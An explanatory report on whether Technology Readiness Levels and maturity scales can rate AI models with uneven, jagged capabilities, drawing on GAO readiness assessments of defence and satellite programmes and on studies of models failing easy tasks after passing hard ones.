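# Whether maturity scales can rate AI systems with uneven capabilities

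## What readiness scales measure and what jagged capability means

Readiness and maturity scales are sets of numbered levels that engineers, funders and auditors use to rate how far a technology has developed. The best known scale has nine, called Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs). At TRL 1, researchers have observed the basic principles, and at TRL 9, the finished technology works in real use. A NASA researcher devised an earlier, seven-level version in 1974, and the US Department of Defense adopted formal assessments in the 1990s, according to the *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. The European Commission later adapted the levels for its research funding.

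Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people use for many different tasks, are hard to place on such a ladder. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the fourth tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on photographs and short videos, with questions that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone stopped running after a bus. Twenty people got 93.1% of the 522 tasks right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6%. The mathematics and vision scores come from different test set-ups, so the gap between them can't be measured exactly. Still, it would be very unusual for a person to solve research-level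 mathematics problems but misread nearly half of everyday scenes.

GPT-6 Astra's TRL depends on what the model is used for. Subscribers already use it through ChatGPT, which supports a rating of 9. A care company that wanted it to watch a camera feed and notice a toddler heading for the stairs would look at the 53.6% and keep the model in the laboratory, at about 4. Averaging the two gives 6 or 7, which is wrong for both uses. More testing of the model would not produce one rating that fits both.

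### The nine levels

The table condenses the European Commission's version of the scale. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied that version to AI in *AI Watch*, a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

| TRL | Definition | Typical evidence or setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Paper studies |
| 2 | Technology concept formulated | Analysis; applications still speculative |
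| 3 | Experimental proof of concept | Laboratory studies of separate elements |
| 4 | Technology validated in the lab | Components joined together, at low fidelity |
| 5 | Technology validated in a relevant environment | Conditions close to real use |
| 6 | Technology demonstrated in a relevant environment | Conditions close to real use, with a fuller prototype |
| 7 | System prototype demonstrated in an operational environment | Real use, with a prototype |
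| 8 | System complete and qualified | Final form, under expected conditions |
| 9 | Actual system proven in an operational environment | Real use, in final form |

Readiness levels are ordered by the conditions under which a technology is tested. According to GAO, each higher level requires a demonstration with greater fidelity in the technology's form, its integration with the rest of the system, and the environment where it runs. The definitions don't specify tasks or a pass mark, which come from the requirements of the programme acquiring the technology.

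Levels 5 and 6 depend on a relevant environment, which Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define as one that simulates the conditions of real production use or comes close enough to them. At level 5 they want conditions that are typical but "not necessarily stressing". An operational environment is real use itself. Suppose a hospital wants a model to draft discharge letters. Doctors who try it on last year's anonymised records, typing their requests as they normally would, are testing it in a relevant environment. The operational environment is the working ward, where half the record may be missing and someone may paste in the wrong page.

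Engineers who build a satellite part can describe its relevant environment in physical terms such as temperature, vacuum and vibration. A language model's environment is mostly what people type into it. Nobody has a full list of those inputs, so judging whether a test environment was "relevant" largely means predicting which requests the model will receive.

Assessors rate only a system's critical technologies. GAO defines these as technologies that are new, or that the programme uses in a new way, and that the system needs to meet its performance requirements within its cost and schedule. In the hospital's software, the model would qualify but the login page would not. GAO warns that a programme may put "heritage technologies", which have already worked in operation, into surroundings different from those in which they originally qualified. A model that millions of people use for email is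 therefore still a critical technology when a hospital first uses it for discharge letters.

### Demonstration, capability and management

People call an AI system mature when others have tested it thoroughly, when it is highly capable, or when the organisation running it has good procedures. These are separate properties, and a technology readiness level (TRL) records only the testing.

A technology can be at TRL 9 and do very little, as a thermostat does, while a more capable system may hardly be in use. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, which the public could not yet use, resolved 2 of 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, proving one and disproving the other. Four other leading models resolved none. GAO states that a readiness assessment does not judge whether a system will meet its performance goals. The assessment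 identifies technologies whose immaturity could cause problems, which is useful because many programmes GAO reviewed ran late or over budget after managers assumed too much about how a technology would mature.

High general capability does not guarantee fitness for a particular job either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. A buyer who reads a capability ranking as a readiness rating will make the expensive mistake of overestimating how ready a model is.

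Organisational maturity models instead rate how well an organisation adopts and manages a technology. The approach goes back to the Capability Maturity Model, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed to assess software contractors. It has five levels, from improvised work to processes that the organisation measures and keeps improving. A bank with an inventory of its models, named owners and a procedure for incidents can score near the top of such a scale and still be running a model that misreads invoices. Good management makes it more likely that someone notices the errors, but it does not make the model read the invoices correctly.

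### What makes capability jagged

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged when its strengths and weaknesses fall very differently from those of people, so that it performs at expert level on many challenging tasks and fails others that most people find simple. The comparison with people is essential to the definition. Everyone is better at some things than at others, so Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, take a whole population as the baseline. A model whose peaks and valleys match that population's counts as smooth. So does a model that is worse than people at everything by the same margin. (They also propose an index that puts a number on the departure.)

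GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hard FrontierMath problems and resolved about 3% of the open Erdős conjectures. That gap is far wider than the one between its mathematics and its visual inference, but it isn't jagged, because mathematicians also do better on problems with known answers than on conjectures nobody has resolved. The model's 53.6% on everyday scenes is the odd result, since people find those scenes easy.

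How jagged a system looks depends on the baseline. Morris and colleagues allow comparison with either adults in general or experts in the task. A model that programs about as well as an average professional has a tall spike in its profile when compared with all adults, but no spike when compared with programmers. Examples that combine results from different systems also call for caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) illustrates jagged intelligence with a gold-medal score by Google's Gemini Deep Think at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a clock-reading test on which the top model was right about half the time. These results show jaggedness in the strict sense only if both came from the same model.

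Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the word "jagged" in a 2023 study of AI and the productivity of knowledge workers. As Morris and colleagues summarize it, the study observed that the line between tasks AI could and could not take over did not follow how difficult people thought the tasks were. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that the related phrase "jagged intelligence" is usually credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the pattern in 1988, when he pointed out that machines could be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic, and that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation compared with perception. Morris and colleagues expect the pattern to last, but concede that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to overcome its own weak spots.

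Jaggedness takes three forms, and they cause different trouble for anyone assigning a rating.

Unevenness across domains is the most familiar kind, and the domains can be narrow. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, each of which three people independently answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra solved 83.4% of the questions that call for fine discrimination but only 27.5% of those that call for counting, even though one correct answer in three tries was enough. Describing the model as "good at vision" would hide that difference. The team also removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the scores understate how well models see in general, and the removals may have affected some categories more than others.

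A model can also fail easier items in a domain where it passes harder ones. For example, it may solve a difficult integral and then make an addition error in the last line. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* calls this kind of pattern jagged competence, which it defines as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. An average score hides such failures. To find them, testers need a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the model, such as how many people get an item right or how long they take. If "easy" meant "models usually pass it", failures on easy items would be rare by definition.

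The remaining form is a change in result when someone rewords the task without changing what it requires. A nurse who asks for a dose "per kilo" should get the same answer as one who asks for it "by body weight". In a related experiment, *EnigmaForge* (2026) has a model read a story, work out certain facts and take the right action, with the question sometimes stated and sometimes only implied. Claude Opus 5.5 came second of all the models at reconstructing the facts and fourteenth at completing the task when nobody stated the question. For GPT-6 Astra, stating the question made no difference. Leaving a question unsaid is a bigger change than rewording it, so the experiment shows sensitivity to presentation in a broad sense but doesn't measure how often a paraphrase alone changes the result.

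### What a single rating takes for granted

Anyone who reads a TRL as a guide to what a system can be trusted with relies on three assumptions.

A readiness level rates one technology for one use. For a pump or a radar, both are easy to identify because the specification names them. They are harder to identify for a foundation model. A general assistant has no single use, and it is unclear what counts as the technology because a model's results depend on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with ARC Prize's standard harness, the program that feeds the model its inputs and carries its notes forward. OpenAI's announcement reports 99.9% with a different set-up. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference for older models on visual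 tasks such as tracing a rope through a tangle. The best model working alone solved 10.6% of the tasks, while agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved between 24.7% and 50.6%. A readiness level would therefore apply to a model in a particular set-up, which the assessor should name.

The second assumption is that the levels are cumulative, meaning that a technology that passes one level could pass every level below it. This is reasonable if the levels are test settings, because a pump that ran for a year at sea would very probably have run on the bench. If a reader takes them for levels of difficulty, a jagged model is a direct counterexample, since it can succeed at hard tasks and fail at easy ones. For TRLs, the assumption only has to hold for test settings, but for scales that grade ability itself, such as from novice to expert, it often has to hold for difficulty.

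Finally, the reader assumes that success in representative tests is good evidence about untested cases. Engineering depends on this assumption. A pump that works at 10 degrees and at 40 should work at 25, because there is no physical reason to expect a failure in between. Requests that look similar to a person may not be similar for a model, and if rewording a request can change the result, a passed test is weaker evidence about similar requests. Testers also tend to focus on cases that people find hard and skip those that seem too simple. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' observation suggests that this is a poor way to choose tests for a model, which may fail on the cases they skip.

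The TRL definitions do not claim that capability matures evenly, so none of this is an error in them. A model can be at TRL 9 for drafting discharge letters in one hospital and very poor at counting tablets in a photograph, because the rating covers only the letters. People assume evenness when they extend the rating beyond the use that was tested. A second hospital with different records might adopt the rating without new tests, the pharmacy might do the same for counting tablets, or a brochure might describe the model as "at TRL 9" without naming a use. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues guard against this last case by tying each level to a stated breadth of use, since a technology confined to a narrow, controlled domain may reach a higher level than one that has to work without such limits.

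## How readiness is assessed and what auditors have found

When a programme puts a proven technology to a new use or into a new environment, assessors have to rate it again. Auditors apply this rule to weapons and spacecraft, and a hospital that adopts another hospital's rating without new tests breaks it. The rule is part of a procedure that GAO developed between 2013 and 2019 with more than 180 experts. Federal agencies already used the same nine levels, but they had no common process for assigning them. GAO's auditors also use the procedure to check programmes' ratings. Their audits are a useful baseline because they mostly concern ordinary hardware, and jagged capability can't cause a fault in a helicopter or a missile.

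### The five steps

The programme manager or the technology's developer first drafts a plan for the assessment. It sets out what decision the assessment will inform, which version of the TRL definitions applies, what evidence will count and how the assessors will handle disagreement. GAO recommends a team of three to five experts from outside the programme, who sign statements of independence. They may come from laboratories or universities, or be retired. The programme manager usually recruits the team and provides the documents it works from, which limits its independence. Where a field has too few experts for a fully independent team, GAO suggests that a separate review board check the work.

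The second step is to list the critical technologies. The manager breaks the system into parts and asks two sets of questions about each. The technical questions are whether the part is new or modified, whether it will run in a different environment, and whether it must do more than it has ever demonstrated. The programme questions include whether a poor understanding of the part could raise costs or delay delivery. A part that gets at least one "yes" in each set is a candidate for the list. The team then confirms or changes the list and records why it left other parts out.

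Listing too many technologies as critical diverts money from those that most need work, but listing too few is worse because nobody rates the ones left out. In 2015 the US Navy assessed its programme for 12 Columbia-class nuclear submarines, which it expected to cost $126 billion. GAO found that the Navy had not identified several technologies as critical and had therefore understated the technical risk. Congress may not have had complete information while it committed more and more money.

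In the third step, the team assigns a TRL to each technology on the list. It first agrees with the manager on what counts as proof. For software at TRL 4, this could be a stand-alone prototype that has processed "fully representative data sets". At TRL 6, the team looks for laboratory results from a prototype close to the final configuration, together with an analysis of how the test environment differs from the operational one. At TRL 7, it needs measurements from the operational environment, compared with the requirements.

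One successful test isn't enough. GAO separates adequate performance, meaning that the tested article met its requirements, from sufficiency, meaning that it did so consistently in enough repetitions to reach statistical significance. Assessors should also interview the people who ran the tests and check for themselves that the article and the test environment were acceptable. They can decline to assign a level if the evidence is inconclusive, though GAO calls such cases unusual.

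The fourth step is the report, which has to include references to specific test results for each rating, down to the chapter or page. Managers check the facts and reply in writing, and if they disagree with a rating, their objection goes into the report with the evidence for it.

Finally, someone has to act on the ratings. A programme with an immature technology can switch to a backup, write a plan for maturing the technology, or revise its cost and schedule. GAO considers it unacceptable to find a technology immature and then carry on as if it will mature on time. One of GAO's better examples is the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft. None of the aircraft's four initial critical technologies was mature when development began, but the programme had named a mature backup for each. After a 2006 assessment confirmed that the technologies were immature, the programme changed all four. The contract still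 rose by $1.2 billion, and GAO concedes that nobody can know what keeping the original technologies would have cost.

### Why the threshold is level 6 or 7

A rating matters most at the start of product development, when a programme stops exploring technologies and commits substantial funding to a design. GAO wants critical technologies to have reached at least TRL 6 by then, and preferably TRL 7. Researchers can still replace a disappointing technology before that point, but once other engineers are designing around it, a problem found late may force them to redo their work. GAO warns that a design is less likely to remain stable if technologies are below TRL 7 at the preliminary design review.

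TRL 6 requires a realistic test, while TRL 7 requires real use. For major defence programmes, US law requires an independent review to find that the technology has worked in a relevant environment, which corresponds to TRL 6. The responsible official can waive this requirement for national security reasons but must explain the waiver to Congress within 30 days. GAO recommends TRL 7, except for equipment such as satellites, which would be impractical to test in space before development.

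GAO's evidence for a threshold goes back to a 1999 study that followed 23 technologies into military and commercial products. The guide reproduces the results for 13 of the technologies, across four products.

| Product | TRLs at programme start | Cost growth | Schedule delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
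| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

Four products are too few to establish a cause. Both troubled products were weapons with five new technologies each, while the other two were commercial products with one or two. GAO notes that the Comanche also suffered from changes to its scope, funding and pace. The table fits the idea that immature technology raises costs, but it doesn't show how much of the extra cost came from immaturity.

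Future Combat Systems, a larger example, was the US Army's plan for a set of 14 weapon systems joined by an information network. In March 2008, after five years and $12 billion, the programme was halfway through its development schedule and budget, but 42 of its 44 critical technologies had still not reached maturity. The Army cancelled it in 2011. GAO lists technical difficulties, the acquisition strategy, cost and weak oversight among the reasons.

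### Starting early on the rapid pathway

Programmes still start with immature technologies, even when they are meant to deliver quickly. The Department of Defense (DOD) has a rapid route, the middle tier of acquisition, for systems that a programme can prototype or field within five years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025 did so with multiple immature technologies. Some of these technologies were at TRL 3 or 4. Seven of the eight programmes currently on the route still have immature technologies.

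"Immature" here means TRL 6 or lower, except for satellite technologies, which GAO counts as mature at TRL 6. This is stricter than the legal test for major programmes. A missile seeker that had worked well in a realistic test, but not yet in real use, would pass the legal test and still count as immature in GAO's figures. The 45% therefore measures how many programmes fell short of GAO's recommended standard, not how many began with laboratory experiments.

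In another respect the figure may be too favourable. Since 2018, 11 programmes have entered the route without naming any critical technologies, which left nothing to rate. One of them, the Army's XM30 infantry combat vehicle, did not name its critical technologies until seven years after it joined, and several turned out to be immature.

GAO contrasts these programmes with the F-15EX fighter, whose critical technologies were at TRL 7 or higher when it entered the rapid route. It moved to full-rate production within five years. The F-15EX succeeded partly because it is an updated version of an aircraft that had been flying for decades, which made the task easier. But the programme to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber is also updating an old aircraft, and it now expects to deliver an initial capability 14 years after joining the rapid route.

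DOD policy helps to explain the numbers. It describes the route as unsuitable for programmes that mainly develop technology, yet it allows programmes to use the route to mature a capability and sets no minimum TRL. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and DOD agreed.

### When the raters disagree

Two groups can rate the same technology differently even when they use the same nine definitions. The July 2026 assessment describes a case in the Army's M-SHORAD Increment 3 programme, which is developing a short-range interceptor to replace the Stinger anti-aircraft missile. Raytheon and Lockheed Martin are each designing and testing a prototype, and the Army plans to choose between them after an operational assessment in the last quarter of fiscal year 2027.

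The contractors and the programme office each assessed the critical technologies. According to GAO, the programme office found some of them less mature than the contractors had reported, and by its account none is fully mature. Officials weren't certain why the ratings differed, but thought the contractors might be interpreting technology maturity "in less restrictive terms". GAO doesn't say which technologies were in dispute or how many levels apart the ratings were.

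The officials' explanation is plausible, because the definitions can be read in more than one way. GAO had already warned in its guide that terms such as "relevant environment" and "operational environment" often mean different things to different organisations. A company that counts a launch at a test range as operational use will award a TRL 7, while an army that reserves the term for soldiers firing the missile in the field will rate the same launch 6, and both can be honest. But two companies competing for one contract also have a reason to prefer the generous reading, and GAO notes that contractors may be too optimistic about maturity, especially before an award. Nothing in the M-SHORAD case shows which explanation is right.

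The disagreement matters because the schedule is tight. The programme plans to start production in the second quarter of fiscal year 2028, two quarters before it expects all its critical technologies to be fully mature. GAO has found in earlier work that gaining even one level can take several years and becomes harder as a technology approaches maturity, so a one-level difference between raters could change the forecast by years. The Army would have learned of this possible delay later if it had simply accepted the contractors' ratings.

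Government managers are also under pressure, because their superiors judge them on whether they deliver on time and within budget. GAO cites anecdotal reports of managers and developers influencing ratings for such reasons. Some agencies try to make ratings more consistent with calculators, which are standard questionnaires that produce a TRL from the answers. Supporters like that different people can repeat the process. Critics worry that assessors will tick boxes instead of thinking about the evidence. A calculator also wouldn't have helped much with the interceptor if the two sides disagreed about what the questions meant.

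Ratings can also fall without any dispute, when better evidence shows that the first rating was too high. On a US programme for polar weather satellites, only 1 of 14 critical technologies was mature at the start, and another proved less mature than expected after the contractor did more verification testing.

### Proven parts in a new place

The rule about new uses exists because programme officials tend to overlook critical technologies they know well. According to GAO, a proven technology can become critical again if there is a change in its environment, its form, fit or function, or how the manufacturer makes it. On the Crusader, a planned artillery system, GAO found that the Army had overestimated the maturity of critical technologies. DOD thought the Army had failed to identify them all partly because it had long experience with some of them.

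GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites*, published in January 2026, describes a much more expensive case. DOD's Space Development Agency is building a constellation of satellites in low Earth orbit to detect and track missiles, including hypersonic weapons, which are dimmer and harder to follow than traditional ballistic missiles. The agency buys a new batch of satellites, called a tranche, every two years. Tranche 0 was a demonstration, and Tranche 1 is the first intended to be useful in operations. The contracts for tracking satellites in the first three tranches totaled about $4.7 billion.

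To save time, the agency wanted to use proven commercial products. It rated various technologies as mature, citing the wide choice of such products. In some cases, though, the products had been used in a different application or configuration. Contractors had to modify infrared sensors and buses, which are the bodies of the satellites with their power and control systems. The commercial buses for Tranche 1 and their flight software needed significant unplanned development. One contractor rated its flight software at TRL 4 when the programme started and intended to reach TRL 6 by the critical design review, when a design should be stable enough to build. It missed that target and had to do extra work.

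The agency didn't reflect this in its ratings. It relied on informal assessments by the contractors, and in documents from August 2024 it stated that the tracking satellites had demonstrated TRL 6 before Tranche 1 began and TRL 7 before Tranche 2. GAO found that this "was not accurate". L3Harris was still demonstrating its Tranche 0 design in orbit, and three other contractors had not demonstrated tracking satellites in low Earth orbit before those tranches began. A self-assessment from July 2024 put Tranche 1 at TRL 7 and Tranche 2 at TRL 8, although the Tranche 2 satellites were further behind in design and development.

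Part of the trouble was that the agency treated each tracking satellite as a single critical technology, even though its infrared sensor, laser communication terminals and flight software were at different stages of maturity. With one rating for the whole satellite, decision-makers couldn't see which part was least mature. The problem of combining uneven ratings therefore also occurs in systems that don't involve AI.

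The sensors show why a new environment calls for a new rating. To find a missile, the software has to filter out unwanted signals. Satellites in low orbit move quickly relative to the Earth's surface, and these ones must detect dimmer targets than older infrared sensors did. DOD's test organisations therefore doubted that good results from traditional sensors would carry over. The agency replied that its Tranche 0 contractors had demonstrated the filtering several times, for a range of targets. This is the right kind of evidence because it comes from the new orbit, but operators had to tell the Tranche 0 satellites when to look, whereas the Tranche 1 satellites are supposed to detect launches by themselves.

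Reused software caused a similar problem in the ground system. General Dynamics, which was building the system, had planned to rely heavily on existing code, but the code was outdated and didn't meet DOD's cybersecurity requirements. The company had estimated this part of the work at $743,000, but by June 2024 its estimate had risen to $6.8 million.

GAO made six recommendations, including that the agency assess the readiness of its new critical technologies. According to GAO, DOD agreed with five and partly agreed with the other. Breaking Defense's *SDA must be ‘more realistic’ about real risks in pricey satellite Tracking* (2026) reports that the agency itself disagreed with the specifics of many of GAO's assertions but promised to work through the recommendations.

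### Which of these faults are specific to AI

Assessments of missiles and satellites also suffer from optimistic suppliers, vague definitions, missing critical technologies and ratings borrowed from an earlier use. These are ordinary management problems, and they would affect an AI programme even if its model had perfectly even abilities.

*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (2015), an MIT study by Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, found similar problems through interviews with employees of seven organisations and a review of those organisations' guidelines. It identified 15 difficulties in three groups: the complexity of systems, planning and review, and the validity of the assessments. Interviews at seven organisations can't establish how common each difficulty is, but they show that practitioners were struggling with the scale years before anyone tried to apply it to a foundation model.

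Medical researchers have applied readiness levels to AI without encountering the problem of uneven capabilities. In *Moving from Bytes to Bedside* (2021), van de Sande and colleagues reviewed 494 studies of AI in intensive care to judge how close the models were to clinical use, and found that most were still in development and testing. Of these studies, 476 were retrospective, meaning they tested models on old patient records. Only 10 were clinical trials, and none evaluated outcomes from a model that was part of routine care.

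A review like this has less information than one of GAO's teams, because the reviewers can rate only the published details of each study. Within that limit, the scale worked. A typical intensive-care model makes one kind of prediction, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis, from a fixed set of measurements. Because the use is clear, the reviewers could assess how far testing had progressed.

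Foundation models are harder to assess, and none of the audits described here rated one, but GAO's guide covers a similar situation. An early-stage technology may have several possible uses and no settled requirements, and GAO accepts that assessing it for all of them may be infeasible. To rate it above the lowest levels, assessors need to know which system it will join and where that system will operate. Hardware usually leaves this stage when a programme adopts it, but a general-purpose model never quite does, so under GAO's procedure a team could justify a high level only for a particular use.

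The team must describe the environment as well as the use. For information technology, GAO divides the environment into physical, logical, data and security parts. The data environment includes formats, data rates and delays. This list suits a payroll system, which treats every correctly formatted entry alike, but it leaves out the wording and meaning of what people type. GAO acknowledges that software on its own is harder to evaluate than software built into a machine, because the hardware limits what embedded code can be asked to do. A chat window puts hardly any limits on what users can ask the software to do.

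The rule about new uses helps only if someone notices that a use or an environment is new. The satellite engineers could have noticed, because the orbit, the targets and the configuration had all changed in ways that an expert would recognise as important. Because a model's capabilities are uneven, a change that looks trivial may matter. A hospital whose doctors switch from typing their notes to dictating them may not regard this as a new use, and then it would have no reason to order another assessment.

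## Evidence that models fail easy tasks after passing hard ones

A hospital whose doctors switch from typing notes to dictating them is at risk only if a model that handled typed notes can fail on dictated ones. Researchers can measure how common such failures are by checking how often a model that passes a hard task fails one that people find easier. If this almost never happened, a scale that grades ability by difficulty could skip the easy tests once a model had passed the hard ones.

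### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares one model's results on hard and easy tasks, as graded by people, with the same settings and surrounding software throughout. It repeats each task, because a single failure may be a random slip. Even an accountant who can add will make a few mistakes in a thousand columns. Nobody strictly meets the cumulative assumption that passing hard tasks means passing easier ones, so the important questions are how often a model fails easy tasks and whether it fails them at random.

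Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, call the chance of getting an item wrong despite having every skill it requires the slip probability. They usually treat slips as random. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI evaluation has borrowed this assumption and that it doesn't hold for models. In classical test theory, which underlies most benchmark averages, a score is true ability plus random error, and the errors cancel out over enough questions. For a model, Jo and Wilson would write something closer to this:

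*score on an item = ability on that item + effect of the phrasing + effect of the settings + effect of the context + random error*

The three effects in the middle are systematic. Running the same prompt a hundred times averages out the random error but doesn't change the effect of the phrasing. Most benchmarks contain only one phrasing of each question, so a wrong answer could mean either that the model can't do the task or that the wording caused it to fail. Jo and Wilson address this by assuming that phrasing effects cancel out across all the ways people would naturally ask the question. A tester then has to sample from those phrasings, but nobody knows their true distribution.

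It is also hard to be sure that an "easy" item and a "hard" one belong on the same difficulty scale. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) tested which abilities ten common benchmarks draw on. For each of ten abilities, such as deduction or recalling facts, it used 2,000 multiple-choice questions to find the model weights that mattered most. It then set those weights, about 1% of the total in one part of the network, to zero and measured how far the benchmark scores fell, as a share of the model's lead over random guessing. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the model's score falls from 75% to 50%, the model has lost half of its lead, and the benchmark depends heavily on that ability.

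Kim and colleagues found that most benchmarks required several abilities. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems told as short stories, depended most on stored knowledge and on understanding how things in a text relate to each other, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. The study tested three small models, so the mix may differ in large ones. Still, a model that fails an easy sum in a story may be able to add, and a tester who wants to know why it failed needs to try the same sum without the story.

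### The consultants and the brand strategy case

The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which tested people working with a model. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the researchers recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, measured each one's initial performance, and randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

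On tasks that involved inventing a product and bringing it to market, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case in which the consultants had to reconcile a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of them answered correctly, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and only 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 had processed the numbers correctly but missed an important point in the interviews, and consultants who trusted its analysis reached the wrong conclusion.

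The experiment shows that a model can help with one realistic assignment and do harm in another that professionals might think equally hard. It doesn't directly test the cumulative assumption, because the researchers made the brand strategy case difficult on purpose, and two kinds of assignment are too few to plot success against difficulty. The drop depends on how far people trusted GPT-4 as well as how good it was. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence of what would happen with a current model.

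The experiment is relevant to who should choose the tests. GAO relies on teams of experts to decide what counts as proof. The consultants were experts in this kind of work, but they had no obvious sign that they would do better by ignoring GPT-4 on the second assignment. Experienced doctors who pick test cases for a model that writes discharge letters could misjudge the model in the same way.

### Accuracy against human difficulty

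Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) came much closer to a fair test in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT (OpenAI), LLaMA (Meta) and BLOOM (BigScience, an open research project) families. The five sets of tasks were sums, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The team phrased the requests in each set in 15 natural ways.

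To grade the tasks, the team asked people how likely an average person was to fail them, then looked for a simple measure that matched the answers. For addition, the best measure was the number of carried digits. On the resulting difficulty scale from 0 to 100, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, and unscrambling the letters "efe" scores about 18.

Models made more mistakes as tasks got harder for people, and the correlation was high in almost every case except BLOOM on sums. Human difficulty is therefore a useful guide to where a model will fail, and it is worth ordering tests by it. But there was hardly any range of easy tasks in which the models stopped making mistakes. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. GPT-4 did better in science,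 where its answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

The cumulative assumption therefore usually held, but not always. The exceptions are enough to rule out skipping the easy tests for these models, though some of the "easy" items weren't very easy. Most of the people who rated them weren't experts, and Zhou and colleagues concede that the difficulty values for some sets run high. The easiest of the three city questions they print, which asks for the largest city within 27 km of Toronto, has a difficulty of about 92. If a whole set is rated that high, errors on its easiest items are weak evidence of failure on simple tasks. The anagrams are better evidence because they start at three letters.

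The team also asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right. Mistakes on easy tasks would do less harm if people reliably caught them, but people did so only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, where checking an answer is simple.

The study left out models that use external tools or reason at length before answering, and nearly all leading models now do both. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in newer systems, including OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. These anecdotes show that the failures persisted in those systems but not how common they were, and those models are now at least two generations behind.

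### Which easy tasks current models still fail

Some earlier weaknesses have disappeared. Morris and colleagues compare two generations of Google's Gemini on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the puzzles but far outperformed the average human contestant on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Because both results come from the same model, this is a true example of jaggedness. The next version, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75% on the puzzles and improved slightly in mathematics. An assessor who had marked Gemini down for visual puzzles would have had to revise that rating after one release.

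GPT-6 Astra's low score on everyday scenes is the clearest recent case of a leading model failing at something most adults can do. The same model also has trouble with counting, another task most adults can do. Both results have a human baseline.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that Astra leads AA-Robotics, an early version of a test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the physical world. Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75. The firm is already adding harder tasks. A lead over other models doesn't show how people would do on the same test, but it suggests that claims that language models can't handle anything physical are too broad. A model that can plan a robot's movements quite well may still have difficulty counting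 objects or inferring why someone stopped running.

A model that scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath is very unlikely to be generally unable to add. But the score doesn't show how often the model gets an easy sum wrong in the middle of a longer job. A test of easy sums is supposed to check whether success on hard problems carries over to easy ones, so its result can't be assumed from the FrontierMath score. Measuring the error rate requires many easy sums.

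Wording used to affect whether models got easy tasks right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that might fail "Add 3913 and 92" and then get "3913 + 92 =" right. In their data, models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive to phrasing than the raw versions, but patches of sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. Leading models now seem to differ in how sensitive they are to wording. In the *EnigmaForge* experiment, leaving the question unstated hurt Claude Opus 5.5's performance but not GPT-6 Astra's.

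GPT-6.2 Astra may have regressed from GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the newer model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted, a problem he says people thought had been solved. This is one commentator's judgement, supported by user feedback that he describes as mostly negative, and he gives no error rate. If he is right, a rating for GPT-6 Astra wouldn't carry over to GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the newer model scores higher on general tests.

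Occasional failures on easy steps matter most in long tasks. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right will finish about 60% of such jobs. To finish 95% of them, it must get about 99.9% of steps right. On a benchmark where completing a job half the time counts as success, a model can pass while failing about 1.4% of steps. That is about 13 times the failure rate acceptable to a user who needs 95% of jobs finished.

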